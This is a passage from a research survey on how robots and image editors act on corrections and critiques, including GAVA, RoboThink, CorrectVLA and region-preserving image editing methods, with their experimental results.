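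The user would probably have wanted the wider rule for a cup or a book, but 5 newtons could be too much for a cream cake. The stored skill includes advice on adjusting the force for rigid and soft surfaces, but not for fragile objects.

Chen and colleagues tested the stored skills with six people, who first taught the robot to place a cup upright on a table and then had it place a pasta box upright on a shelf. The robot needed an average of 0.83 corrections on the second task when it used the skills from the cup task, compared with 4.67 without them. When nobody corrected it on the second task, the robot succeeded for four of the six people with the skills and for none without them.

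These results show the benefits of applying corrections widely, but the experiment couldn't reveal much about the downsides. The researchers chose the two tasks for their similar difficulties, so a rule from one was likely to suit the other. A test of scope would also include a task where the stored rule is wrong, such as one with a fragile object, and count how often the robot follows the rule anyway. Neither team reports such a test.

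### Adding a push or a demonstration

A physical push and a verbal correction can each clarify the other. If someone pushes a robot's arm away from a cup, they may want it to avoid cups or to take a more direct route to its goal. Saying "Not so close" rules out the second reading, and the push shows roughly how far away the arm should stay.

*QuickLAP* (2025) describes a system that combines the two. Like FLEX, it represents what the user wants as weights on features such as distance from an obstacle. In one experiment with a robot arm, the researchers compared the weights the system inferred with the correct ones.

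| What the system used to update the weights | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The push alone | 0.102 |
| The words alone | 0.043 |
| Both | 0.044 |

Words more than halved the error, and adding the push made no clear difference. But the "words alone" version still used the push. The language model that interpreted the words received a detailed description of it, and the system left the push out only when it calculated the new weights. The experiment therefore shows that a push needs words, but it doesn't test whether words are enough without a push. The researchers expect the push to matter more when the language is more ambiguous or the feedback is noisier.

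A demonstration can similarly clarify what a critique means. If someone says "stay low" and then guides the arm along a path close to the table, the robot can infer that "low" refers to the arm's height above the table, not its speed. However, the person has to stop what they are doing to move the arm, and one demonstration may still fit several rules. A path that avoids a full cup could mean avoiding this cup, all cups or anything that could spill. To distinguish between these rules, the person would also have to show the robot what to do with an empty cup.

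### Showing the chosen region before editing

An image editor can mark the part it will change before editing it. InterCoG first describes in words where the target is. It then produces a copy of the picture with the target outlined in red and shaded, rewrites the instruction, and edits the image. The researchers also tested versions without some of these steps.

| How the system locates the target | Share of the change inside the target's box | Quality of the edit (1 to 5) |
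|---|---|---|
| No separate step | 0.70 | 3.15 |
| Description only | 0.76 | 3.57 |
| Marked picture only | 0.74 | 3.23 |
| Description and marked picture | 0.89 | 4.02 |

The description and the marked picture each helped a little alone, and much more together. Wan and colleagues explain that the description identifies which object the user means but gives only its rough position. The marked picture gives a precise position but doesn't help with phrases that need reasoning, such as those about how objects relate to each other.

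An edit took 136 seconds with the extra steps. When the researchers switched them off in the finished system, an edit took 63 seconds and the share inside the box fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

A person could also look at the marked picture that InterCoG makes for its own use. If the wrong hand is shaded, the user can stop the edit before it starts, as RePlan's users can by changing its boxes. This would work even when the system is confident but wrong, and so wouldn't ask a question. But the user would have to check every edit, including the many that the system gets right. Wan and colleagues didn't test how often people would catch a mistake this way.

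Checking afterwards is less reliable. Ding and colleagues had a VLM compare each finished edit with the original image and the instruction, describe any problems, and write a new instruction for a second edit. With Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge, this lowered the pass rate for choosing the right object for three of the five editors, including Seedream 4.0, which fell from 53.4% to 49.5%. The other two gained 1.5 points each. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, one editor improved, one got worse and three barely changed.

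The VLM's instructions probably explain this. They listed problems with realism, scene logic, the environment and cultural details, but not changes to the wrong object. The second edit could also disturb something the first had got right. It was slow too, taking more than two minutes, compared with about 6 seconds to write the critique.

### Asking which part the critic means

A question is the most direct remedy, and Bolt's colleagues had already built spoken questions into Put-That-There. The difficulty is deciding when a question is worth the interruption. In simple cases, a system should ask if

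cost of asking < probability of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess

Suppose an edit takes 136 seconds and a wrong one has to be done again. If two hands fit the words equally well, guessing wastes an average of 68 seconds, so a question that takes the user 5 seconds is worth asking. If the system is 95% sure which hand the user means, guessing wastes about 7 seconds on average, and the question is hardly worth asking. A robot that might knock over a cup should ask more readily, because it can't undo the spill.

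This rule works only if the system's confidence is accurate. If its confidence is 95% but it is right only half the time, it will rarely ask when it should.

The choice of question also matters. According to *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), in 2013 Deits and colleagues had a robot choose the question expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which for equally likely options is the base-2 logarithm of their number. In the picture of three people with six hands, the uncertainty is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Asking "Left or right?" leaves three hands and removes 1 bit, while asking "Whose hand?" leaves two and removes about 1.6 bits, so "Whose hand?" is the better first question.

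A question can also establish which situations a correction applies to, which a mark can't do. After "not so close", the robot could ask, "Only when the cup is full?" But the possible rules are much harder to list than the hands in a picture, and people would soon tire of a robot that asked about the scope of every correction.

### Corrections that are clear but false

A correction can name a place unambiguously and still be wrong. For example, someone may tell a household robot that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2 when it is somewhere else. Most systems that learn from corrections assume that the person is right.

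Cheng and colleagues developed GAVA, which treats a correction as a hypothesis. Until the robot has seen evidence for or against it, GAVA compares four responses: accept the correction, reject it, go and look, or ask the speaker. The risks of the first two are

risk of accepting = probability that the correction is false × cost of following a false correction

risk of rejecting = probability that the correction is true × cost of ignoring a true one

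In the saltshaker example, GAVA gives the correction a 50% chance of being true. Either mistake has a penalty of 1, so accepting and rejecting each have a risk of 0.5. Asking has a penalty of 0.25 and looking has a penalty of 0.10, so GAVA looks. The robot finds the cabinet closed, which isn't evidence either way, so it opens the door. It sees a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the correction. GAVA counts a location as wrong only after the robot has seen everything in it, so failing to notice the saltshaker from across the room wouldn't be enough.

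Asking is less attractive if the speaker may not know the answer. One set of values from the experiments has a question cost 1.75 and a mistake cost 6. The reply settles the matter 70% of the time, and 90% of those replies are correct. With a 50% chance that the correction is true, the total risk of asking is

1.75 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 6 = 3.07

The second term covers replies that don't resolve the ambiguity, so the robot has to guess, at a risk of 3. The third covers wrong replies. Guessing without asking also has a risk of 3, so asking isn't worth its penalty. Looking takes one or two actions, each with a penalty of 1, and is better than either asking or guessing.

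The researchers tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks. They gave the robot pairs of corrections, one true and one false, that named different places for the same object, so a robot that always accepted corrections was right half the time. In 340 trials with unreliable speakers, GAVA made the right decision every time, and in 306 of them it first went to look. A version that assumed replies were always helpful and correct made the wrong decision in 7.6% of trials.

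Looking every time is slow, so the researchers also gave GAVA statistics on where objects usually are. This saved the equivalent of about half an action per trial but led to four wrong decisions in 340 trials. In a further 308 trials, GAVA again made four wrong decisions, while a robot that relied on the same statistics without looking or asking made 32.

The experiments don't settle whether looking is better than asking. When the robot had no statistics, being able to look reduced the combined penalty for actions, questions and mistakes by about 1.8 units per trial. With the statistics, the reduction was about 0.2, too small to distinguish from chance. Every method also completed every task, because a robot that found the wrong cabinet empty searched elsewhere. False corrections therefore caused only delays in these tests.

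The setting was also easier than a real kitchen. The simulation gave the robot a complete and accurate list of what was in each place, the speakers were software rather than people, and Cheng and colleagues left out ambiguous references.

Image critiques can be false too, and trained critics often report faults in good images. An editor could also check the critique first, for example by counting the fingers in the marked hand before repainting it. But it would need a model to count them, and that model might make the same mistake as the critic, whereas GAVA could rely on data from the simulation.

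A false critique can also be hard to tell from an ambiguous one. Suppose a critic writes that the left hand has six fingers, and the hand on the left of the picture has five. A system that checks only that hand will reject the critique. But if the person in the picture is facing the viewer, their left hand is on the right of the picture, and the system should count those fingers too before deciding that the critic is wrong.

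## Whether the system changes what the critique names and nothing else

A system can make the wrong change even when a critique is true and clearly names one place. A robot may keep reaching for the butter after someone says "the milk, not the butter". An image editor may remove a sixth finger but also alter the person's face. The system has to link the words to the right place and also use them to determine what changes and what stays the same.

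### Robots that follow the scene instead of the words

A robot can complete its task without using the instruction. If one scene in the training data always came with a request for the butter, the policy can learn to pick up the butter whenever it receives images of that scene. To test for this, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene the same and changed only the object named in the instruction, always to one that was visible and within reach.

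| Policy | Setting | Went for the named object | Went for the scene's usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Fast-WAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Physical robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Physical robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The new instruction rarely changed which object the robot chose, although it did reach the policies. Simple classifiers could identify the object it named from a policy's internal values. The text also affected how well the robot moved. On the same group of simulated tasks, replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence lowered GR00T N1.7's success from 98.5% to 52.8%.

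The training data probably explains much of this. Many tasks in LIBERO-Goal, another group of tasks in the same simulator, share one scene, so the images don't show which task the user wants. There, an unrelated sentence cut all four policies' success rates from at least 97% to 12% or less. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark whose scenes require the robot to use the text, also found that π0.5 could locate a newly named object when only the instruction changed.

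*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) proposes a remedy that works while the robot is running. The system predicts the movement with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference. This can help when the instruction shifts the movement weakly in the right direction, but not when it shifts the movement in the wrong direction, as often happens with corrections that a policy has never learned.

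### Teaching a policy to use feedback

RoboThink addresses this problem for corrections to movement. Zhang and colleagues added an offset, which they call a "drift", to the robot's commands. The AI agent monitoring the robot was usually Claude Opus 5.5, and the policy was Fast-WAM.

Putting the agent's feedback in the untrained policy's prompt lowered success from 0.42 to 0.16 under a random drift and from 0.09 to 0.00 under a constant drift, which added the same offset to every dimension of movement.

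To test whether the policy used the content of the feedback, the researchers gave it feedback describing a drift in one direction, then in the opposite direction. The planned movement changed in the same way both times, so the policy was reacting to the presence of extra text rather than its content. When there was no drift, adding a 38-word note with no useful content reduced the success rate from 0.96 to 0.51.

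The researchers then taught the policy what the feedback meant. The robot attempted training tasks under various drifts while the agent estimated each drift, and software used the estimate to correct the policy's plan:

corrected movement = planned movement − estimated drift

The policy learned to make the corrected movement when given the matching feedback. The agent's estimates of the drift were enough for training, so the researchers didn't need to provide the true drift.

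Each recorded moment has only one piece of feedback, so the policy could still learn to predict the correction from the images and ignore the text, just as it can learn from the scene to pick up the butter. Counterfactual feedback removes this shortcut. In half of the training examples, software replaces the feedback with a description of a different drift and changes the target movement to match.

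Suppose the plan at some moment is to move 5 cm forward. One example pairs the camera image with "push right, slightly" and a target of 5 cm forward and 1 cm right. Another pairs the same image with "push left, slightly" and a target of 5 cm forward and 1 cm left. The policy can match both targets only by using the words. In a further tenth of the examples, the text says there is no feedback, and the target is the original plan.

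Which part of the policy receives the text also matters. Fast-WAM has a video module, which represents how the scene should unfold during the task, and a smaller action module, which turns that representation into movement. "Push right" isn't a task, so it distorts the video module's representation. It changed the module's internal values two thirds as much as the instruction for a completely different task did.

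The researchers tested this with perfect feedback about the drift. When only the action module received the feedback, the success rate was 0.64 under constant drift and 0.76 under random drift. When both modules received it, the rates were 0.40 and 0.64. When only the video module received it, they were 0.02 and 0.40, about the same as without feedback.

The next table shows how the parts of the method add up when the feedback comes from Claude Opus 5.5.

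| Training | Constant drift | Random drift |
|---|---|---|
| None, with feedback in the prompt | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Both modules receive the feedback | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Only the action module receives it | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Learned markers also separate feedback from instruction | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Counterfactual feedback added | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Eight times as many training episodes | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Counterfactual feedback made the largest difference, apparently by making changes to the plan follow the feedback more closely. The researchers measured the cosine between the direction in which the plan changed and the direction the feedback described, where 1 is an exact match and 0 means no relation. Adding counterfactual feedback raised the cosine from 0.69 to 0.91. The final policy reached 0.95 and moved the other way when it received the opposite feedback.

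How the feedback names a location also matters. On a robot with two arms, the drift affected individual joints. The cosine for random offsets was 0.36 when the feedback numbered the joints, as in "left joint 3", and 0.88 when it used names such as "shoulder" and "elbow". A number identifies a joint just as precisely, but the policy was much worse at linking it to the right part of the arm.

The method worked on other policies and robots, though not equally well. GR00T N1.7's success rate rose from 0.02 to 0.53 under constant drift and from 0.24 to 0.70 under random drift. Across 50 two-arm tasks, Fast-WAM's success rate rose from 0.12 to 0.74 and from 0.31 to 0.56. For a mobile robot in unfamiliar kitchens, it rose only from 0.00 to 0.25 and from 0.03 to 0.30.

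All of these results come from simulation, and the robot stood still for about eight seconds during each call to the agent. The agent also reported drifts that weren't there. A policy that has learned to follow feedback will also follow false feedback, so these reports helped lower Fast-WAM's success rate in runs without drift from 0.96 to 0.89.

### Correcting a robot that has started the wrong task

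The correction "The milk, not the butter" changes the goal, so RoboThink's agent rewrites the instruction and leaves the policy as it is. But when the researchers gave Fast-WAM the right instruction after it had carried out three chunks of the wrong task, it completed the right task in only 7% of attempts. The policy had learned to follow instructions from ordinary starting positions, and it might now have the wrong object in its gripper.

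The solution is to undo the movement first. The robot opens its gripper, carries out its past commands in reverse and then follows the new instruction. This raised success to 91%.

Undoing the robot's movement can also waste good work, if the agent merely reworded a vague request that the robot was already carrying out correctly. In tests with reworded requests under constant drift, undoing after every rewrite lowered success from 0.81 to 0.59. The final system therefore undoes the movement only when the agent reports that the robot is doing the wrong task, or when the agent first replaces an instruction that wasn't the user's request.

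The results for changing objects need some caution. In one test, the robot received the name of the wrong grocery, and only the agent knew which one the user wanted. The robot delivered the right one in 53% of attempts without the agent's help and in 98% with it. The right grocery was always the scene's usual object, so the habit that Jiang and colleagues found probably helped. A similar test with whole tasks is better evidence, because those tasks share a scene. In that test, success rose from 0% without the agent to 96% with it.

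Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the robot can reverse what it has done. Retracing a movement can't undo some effects, such as spilled coffee.

### Turning one sentence into a change of movement

RoboThink, like RT-H and Yell At Your Robot, depends on a policy that has learned to use the words it receives. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) examines what a person can correct without training the policy.

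They ran two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks outside the policies' training set. One annotator then sorted the instructions that led to failures into four types.

| Type of failure | What the robot does | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Misreads a phrase such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes the wrong object although the instruction names the right one | 25% | 22% |
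| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right target but misjudges how far or how hard to move | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

In the largest group of errors, the robot used the wrong frame of reference. "The middle bowl" meant the middle one in a row on the table, but the robot took the bowl in the middle of the camera image. "The back bowl" meant the one nearest the robot, but the robot took the one on the left.

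The researchers' system, CorrectVLA, deals only with execution misalignment. A person watches a failed attempt once and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, turns it into four values:

| Dimension | Direction | Size | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Down | More | 1.0 to 2.0 seconds |

Software then adds the correction to the policy's own movement:

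new movement = policy's movement + weight × envelope

The weight gives the direction and size of the correction. "Slightly" means a size between 0.3 and 0.5 of the largest step the robot's controller permits, "more" between 0.5 and 0.8, and "much" between 0.8 and 1.0. The envelope rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the time window, so the correction starts and stops gradually, and the policy acts alone outside the window.

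Such a correction only has to return the robot to a position from which the policy can finish. In one attempt to put a bowl in a drawer, the arm got stuck at the drawer until time ran out. Half a second of extra downward movement at the start was enough for the policy to complete the task.

In simulation, Kwon and colleagues reran failed attempts with corrections added. They recovered 65 of 139 failures on tasks the policy had trained on and 33 of 328 on other tasks. The second share is low partly because only 64 of the 328 failures came from the 13 instructions in the right category, and the researchers wrote corrections for just four of those 13.

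Some of these attempts might have succeeded on a second try anyway, and the researchers didn't compare CorrectVLA with a plain retry. They also corrected only failed attempts, so the totals can't show whether a correction spoils attempts that would have succeeded. In one further test, they applied the same correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. The correction, which was to move slightly forward and down between 2.6 and 2.8 seconds, fixed five of the nine failures and broke eight of the 41 successes. It gave the right place and time for an error that most attempts didn't contain.

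The method did better on a physical robot, where the researchers applied each correction to all ten trials in a run. They had moved the robot's base, so it missed objects in much the same way each time. In each of two conditions with the original object, success rose from 10 of 30 trials to all 30. With a new object, it rose from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write.

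The policy failed at folding a shirt and stacking boxes in all 30 trials, with or without a correction. It abandoned these tasks partway through, and a small push can't supply a missing plan. A push also can't specify "the other bowl", so it can't correct the largest group of failures.

The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so the study doesn't show how well other people would judge the size and timing. The policy also doesn't learn from the sentence, and each new task requires a new sentence.

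### Why AI critics failed in one experiment and succeeded in another

Kwon and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini watch the videos of failures and produce the four values itself. It had up to ten attempts at each correction and recovered none of the failures. They conclude that the method works because of the person's sense of size and timing. In the RoboThink experiments, however, six AI agents raised success under drift to between 76% and 91%.

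RoboThink's extra training doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues also took a policy without that training and subtracted the agent's estimates directly from its commands, much as CorrectVLA adds its corrections. That policy succeeded 84% of the time under constant drift and 93% under random drift.

The agents in RoboThink had better information than GPT-5 mini, which had only a video from which to judge how large a movement was missing. They received a table of how far the software had commanded the hand to move and how far the hand had moved, in centimetres and degrees. In one case, the command was 8.5 cm to the left and the hand moved 9.8 cm, so the agent could find the error by subtraction. The prompt also included a warning that a constant offset might be present. One agent, gpt-oss-120b, received the table and no images, and the robot still succeeded in 78% and 76% of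 attempts.

The errors also differed in kind. A drift lasts for the whole attempt, so a rough estimate of its size is useful at any time, and the agent can revise it at the next call. CorrectVLA needs the size and timing of a brief error, sometimes within a fifth of a second. RoboThink's table would probably not reveal such an error, because the arm may go exactly where the policy commands even though the command is wrong.

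Stronger models may account for some of the gap. Across ten agents in the RoboThink tests, the robot's success correlated strongly with the accuracy of the agent's estimates (0.96). Kwon and colleagues doubt that a stronger model alone would be enough, citing other work in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and misjudged lift heights and timing. They tested only GPT-5 mini, so the question is open. But gpt-oss-120b, the cheapest of the six agents, did well without seeing the robot, which suggests that the table and the simpler error mattered more than the strength of the model.

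### Learning which words help

A policy that responds unpredictably to words may still respond well to some of them. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, search for those words without changing the policy.

A VLM first describes videos of the robot at work, step by step. A language model then writes 16 variants of each sequence of descriptions, changing the verbs, the names of objects or both. The robot tries them all, and the researchers measure

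improvement = success with the new phrases − success with the original instruction

A small VLM learns to produce the best phrases from the current camera images, so it can respond when the scene changes. In one trial, a person took a green cube out of the correct basket. With only the original instruction, the robot put it in the wrong basket. The trained model gave the instruction "Put the green block in the blue bin", and the robot recovered.

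New phrases can also lower the robot's success rate, so before the robot starts, another component predicts how much they will help. If the prediction is too low, the system keeps the original instruction. The researchers set the threshold using cases where the new phrases had lowered success. With 20 such cases, they would set it at the 19th-lowest prediction, and a new harmful case of the same kind would then have at most a 10% chance of exceeding it.

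| Share of harmful cases in which the system still used new phrases | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of zero | 38.92% | 61.11% |
| Threshold set from harmful cases | 9.31% | 2.22% |

Most of the benefit in simulation came from keeping the original instruction when the prediction for the new phrase was poor. The original instructions succeeded in about 70% of attempts on average. Always using the new phrases gave 70.9%, while using them selectively gave 75.0%, or 76.0% with the stricter threshold.

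The physical robot gained more. When it sorted two cubes into baskets, its success rate rose from 56.7% to 93.3% without the stricter threshold and to 90.0% with it. On a microwave task, new phrases lowered the success rate on a reworded request from 66.7% to 46.7%, and the stricter threshold raised it to 70.0%.

The guarantee covers only situations like those used to set the threshold. The search can't find an instruction that makes the policy perform a skill it lacks. Seven of 13 new combinations of tasks failed every time, whatever instructions the system gave the robot. The method improves instructions for whole tasks and steps, so the policy would still need another way to receive a person's correction such as "slightly lower".

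### Edits that spill outside the intended region

Image editors usually follow the instruction, but they often change too much. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, give the example of "add glasses", which can also alter a person's hair and skin. Removing a sign can change the lighting of the whole scene. This happens because the editor regenerates the entire image, including the parts it should keep.

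An editor can also find the right object but change the wrong thing about it. *DLEBench* (2026), a test of edits to small objects, distinguishes two such errors. In one, the editor makes the requested change but alters other details, such as turning a T-shirt into a hoodie when asked only to change its colour. In the other, it changes the wrong part of the object, such as painting a tyre red instead of the wheel's hub. Given a critique of a malformed hand, an editor could similarly fix the hand but remove a ring, or redraw the thumb when the fault is in another finger.

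An image editor can limit unwanted changes by finding the region to edit during editing and keeping everything else close to the original. It has one set of internal features for the original image and another for the image it is generating. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Where to Edit*, point out that the type of edit determines which set to use for finding the region. Removing an object requires the original's features, because the object exists only there. Adding an object requires the new image's features, and replacing one requires both.

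The method first makes a rough guess at the region to edit, using the parts of the image most related to the instruction. It averages the features inside and outside this rough region, then assigns each patch of the image to whichever average it resembles more. At three of the 28 steps, it resets everything outside the resulting region to a suitably noisy version of the original.

A critique would first have to be turned into one of these operations. "The snake is missing" calls for an addition and "the hand has six fingers" for a removal, but "the hand is wrong" could call for either.

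Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SR-Edit*, find the region by letting the editor show where it wants to make changes. The system makes a quick first version of the edit and subtracts the original, pixel by pixel. Software keeps the large, connected areas of change and treats the scattered remainder as accidental. During the next steps, the system nudges the remainder back towards the original:

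correction = −strength × (predicted image − original image), outside the region only

It then repeats the process with a better estimate of the region.

Wang and colleagues checked the assumption behind this on edits by Qwen-Image-Edit, an open image editor. Inside the regions people had marked, the average change was 2.3 times as large as outside them, and 7.7 times as large after the researchers discounted small changes. Unwanted changes therefore tend to be weak and scattered.

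The assumption fails if the editor makes a strong change in the wrong place. If it repaints the wrong cup, SR-Edit will treat that cup as the intended region and protect the right one from change. SR-Edit may also miss small repairs, because it discards any area of change under 1,000 pixels. In a square image 1,000 pixels wide, the box around the ballerina's malformed hand would cover about 2,100 pixels. Removing one finger could change fewer than 1,000 pixels, and SR-Edit might then put the finger back.

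In *FineEdit*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the user draw a box around the area to change, so the editor doesn't have to guess where it is. The editor receives the original image and a copy in which the box is blank. They trained it on 1.2 million pairs of images with boxes, then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first is a VLM's score for the requested change inside the box. The second combines a VLM's score for the area outside the box with a measure of how little the pixels there have changed. Like BoxFlow-GRPO, FineEdit judges regions separately, but its second reward discourages changes outside the box.

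All three methods have results for versions of Qwen-Image-Edit. The table compares each one with its own starting point.

| Method | Source of the region | Preservation outside the region | Success of the requested edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Editor's internal features | Consistency: 90.14 to 94.37 | Instruction following: 70.80 to 71.15 |
| SR-Edit | Difference between original and first edit | Structural similarity (SSIM): 0.87 to 0.94 | Match with the description (CLIP): 26.99 to 26.90 |
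| FineEdit | User's box | Pixel similarity (PSNR): 27.1 to 34.7 | Compliance, out of 5: 4.56 to 4.80 |

The table shows that an editor can preserve more of the image without doing the requested edit noticeably worse. It doesn't show which method is best, because the measures and test images differ.

An editor that preserves the rest of an image may still follow the instruction poorly. GRAG, an earlier method that He and colleagues tested on the same editor, raised consistency to 93.33 but lowered instruction following to 67.31. In the FineEdit tests, an editor called Asuka-flux scored a perfect 5.00 for preserving everything outside the box but only 2.20 for following the prompt.

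Keeping the background fixed can also cause new faults. When Qwen-Image-Edit shifted the viewpoint of a picture, the method by He and colleagues sometimes restored parts of the original view, and the result looked like two photographs stitched together. SR-Edit once turned a cabin into a mixture of cabin and tent because it preserved part of the cabin that it should have replaced.

FineEdit's two rewards provide the clearest evidence for judging the regions separately. When Xu and colleagues trained the same model with one reward for the whole image, compliance rose from 4.67 to 4.74, but PSNR outside the box fell from 34.4 to 32.7, or nearly 50% more squared error. With separate rewards, compliance rose to 4.80 and PSNR to 34.7. The separate rewards included PSNR, so the PSNR comparison favours them.

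PSNR outside a box also misses some damage and penalises some correct changes. A box around a hand may contain a ring and part of a sleeve, and the measure does not cover damage to either. If an editor removes a lamp, its light should disappear from the wall too, but the measure counts that as an error when the wall lies outside the box.

Chen and colleagues use words to judge these cases. In their training method, ARRO, a VLM compares each edit with the original and lists missing requested changes and unrequested changes. A language model merges the lists for several edits of the same image into one checklist and removes any change that the instruction directly implies. The VLM then checks every edit against this checklist, and each kind of error produces its own reward. The lists are critiques, and they can cover a lost ring as well as a damaged background.

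On 600 test images, ARRO reduced pixel changes outside the intended region by 8.4%. It also raised the average EditScore, an automatic measure of edit quality, from 5.21 to 5.88. When the researchers trained the editor on EditScore's own ratings of instruction following and consistency, it scored only 3.78, so the checklist worked much better than those two ratings. ARRO can still change things it should leave alone. Given "Include a delicious cake", it added the cake but removed the dish that was already there.
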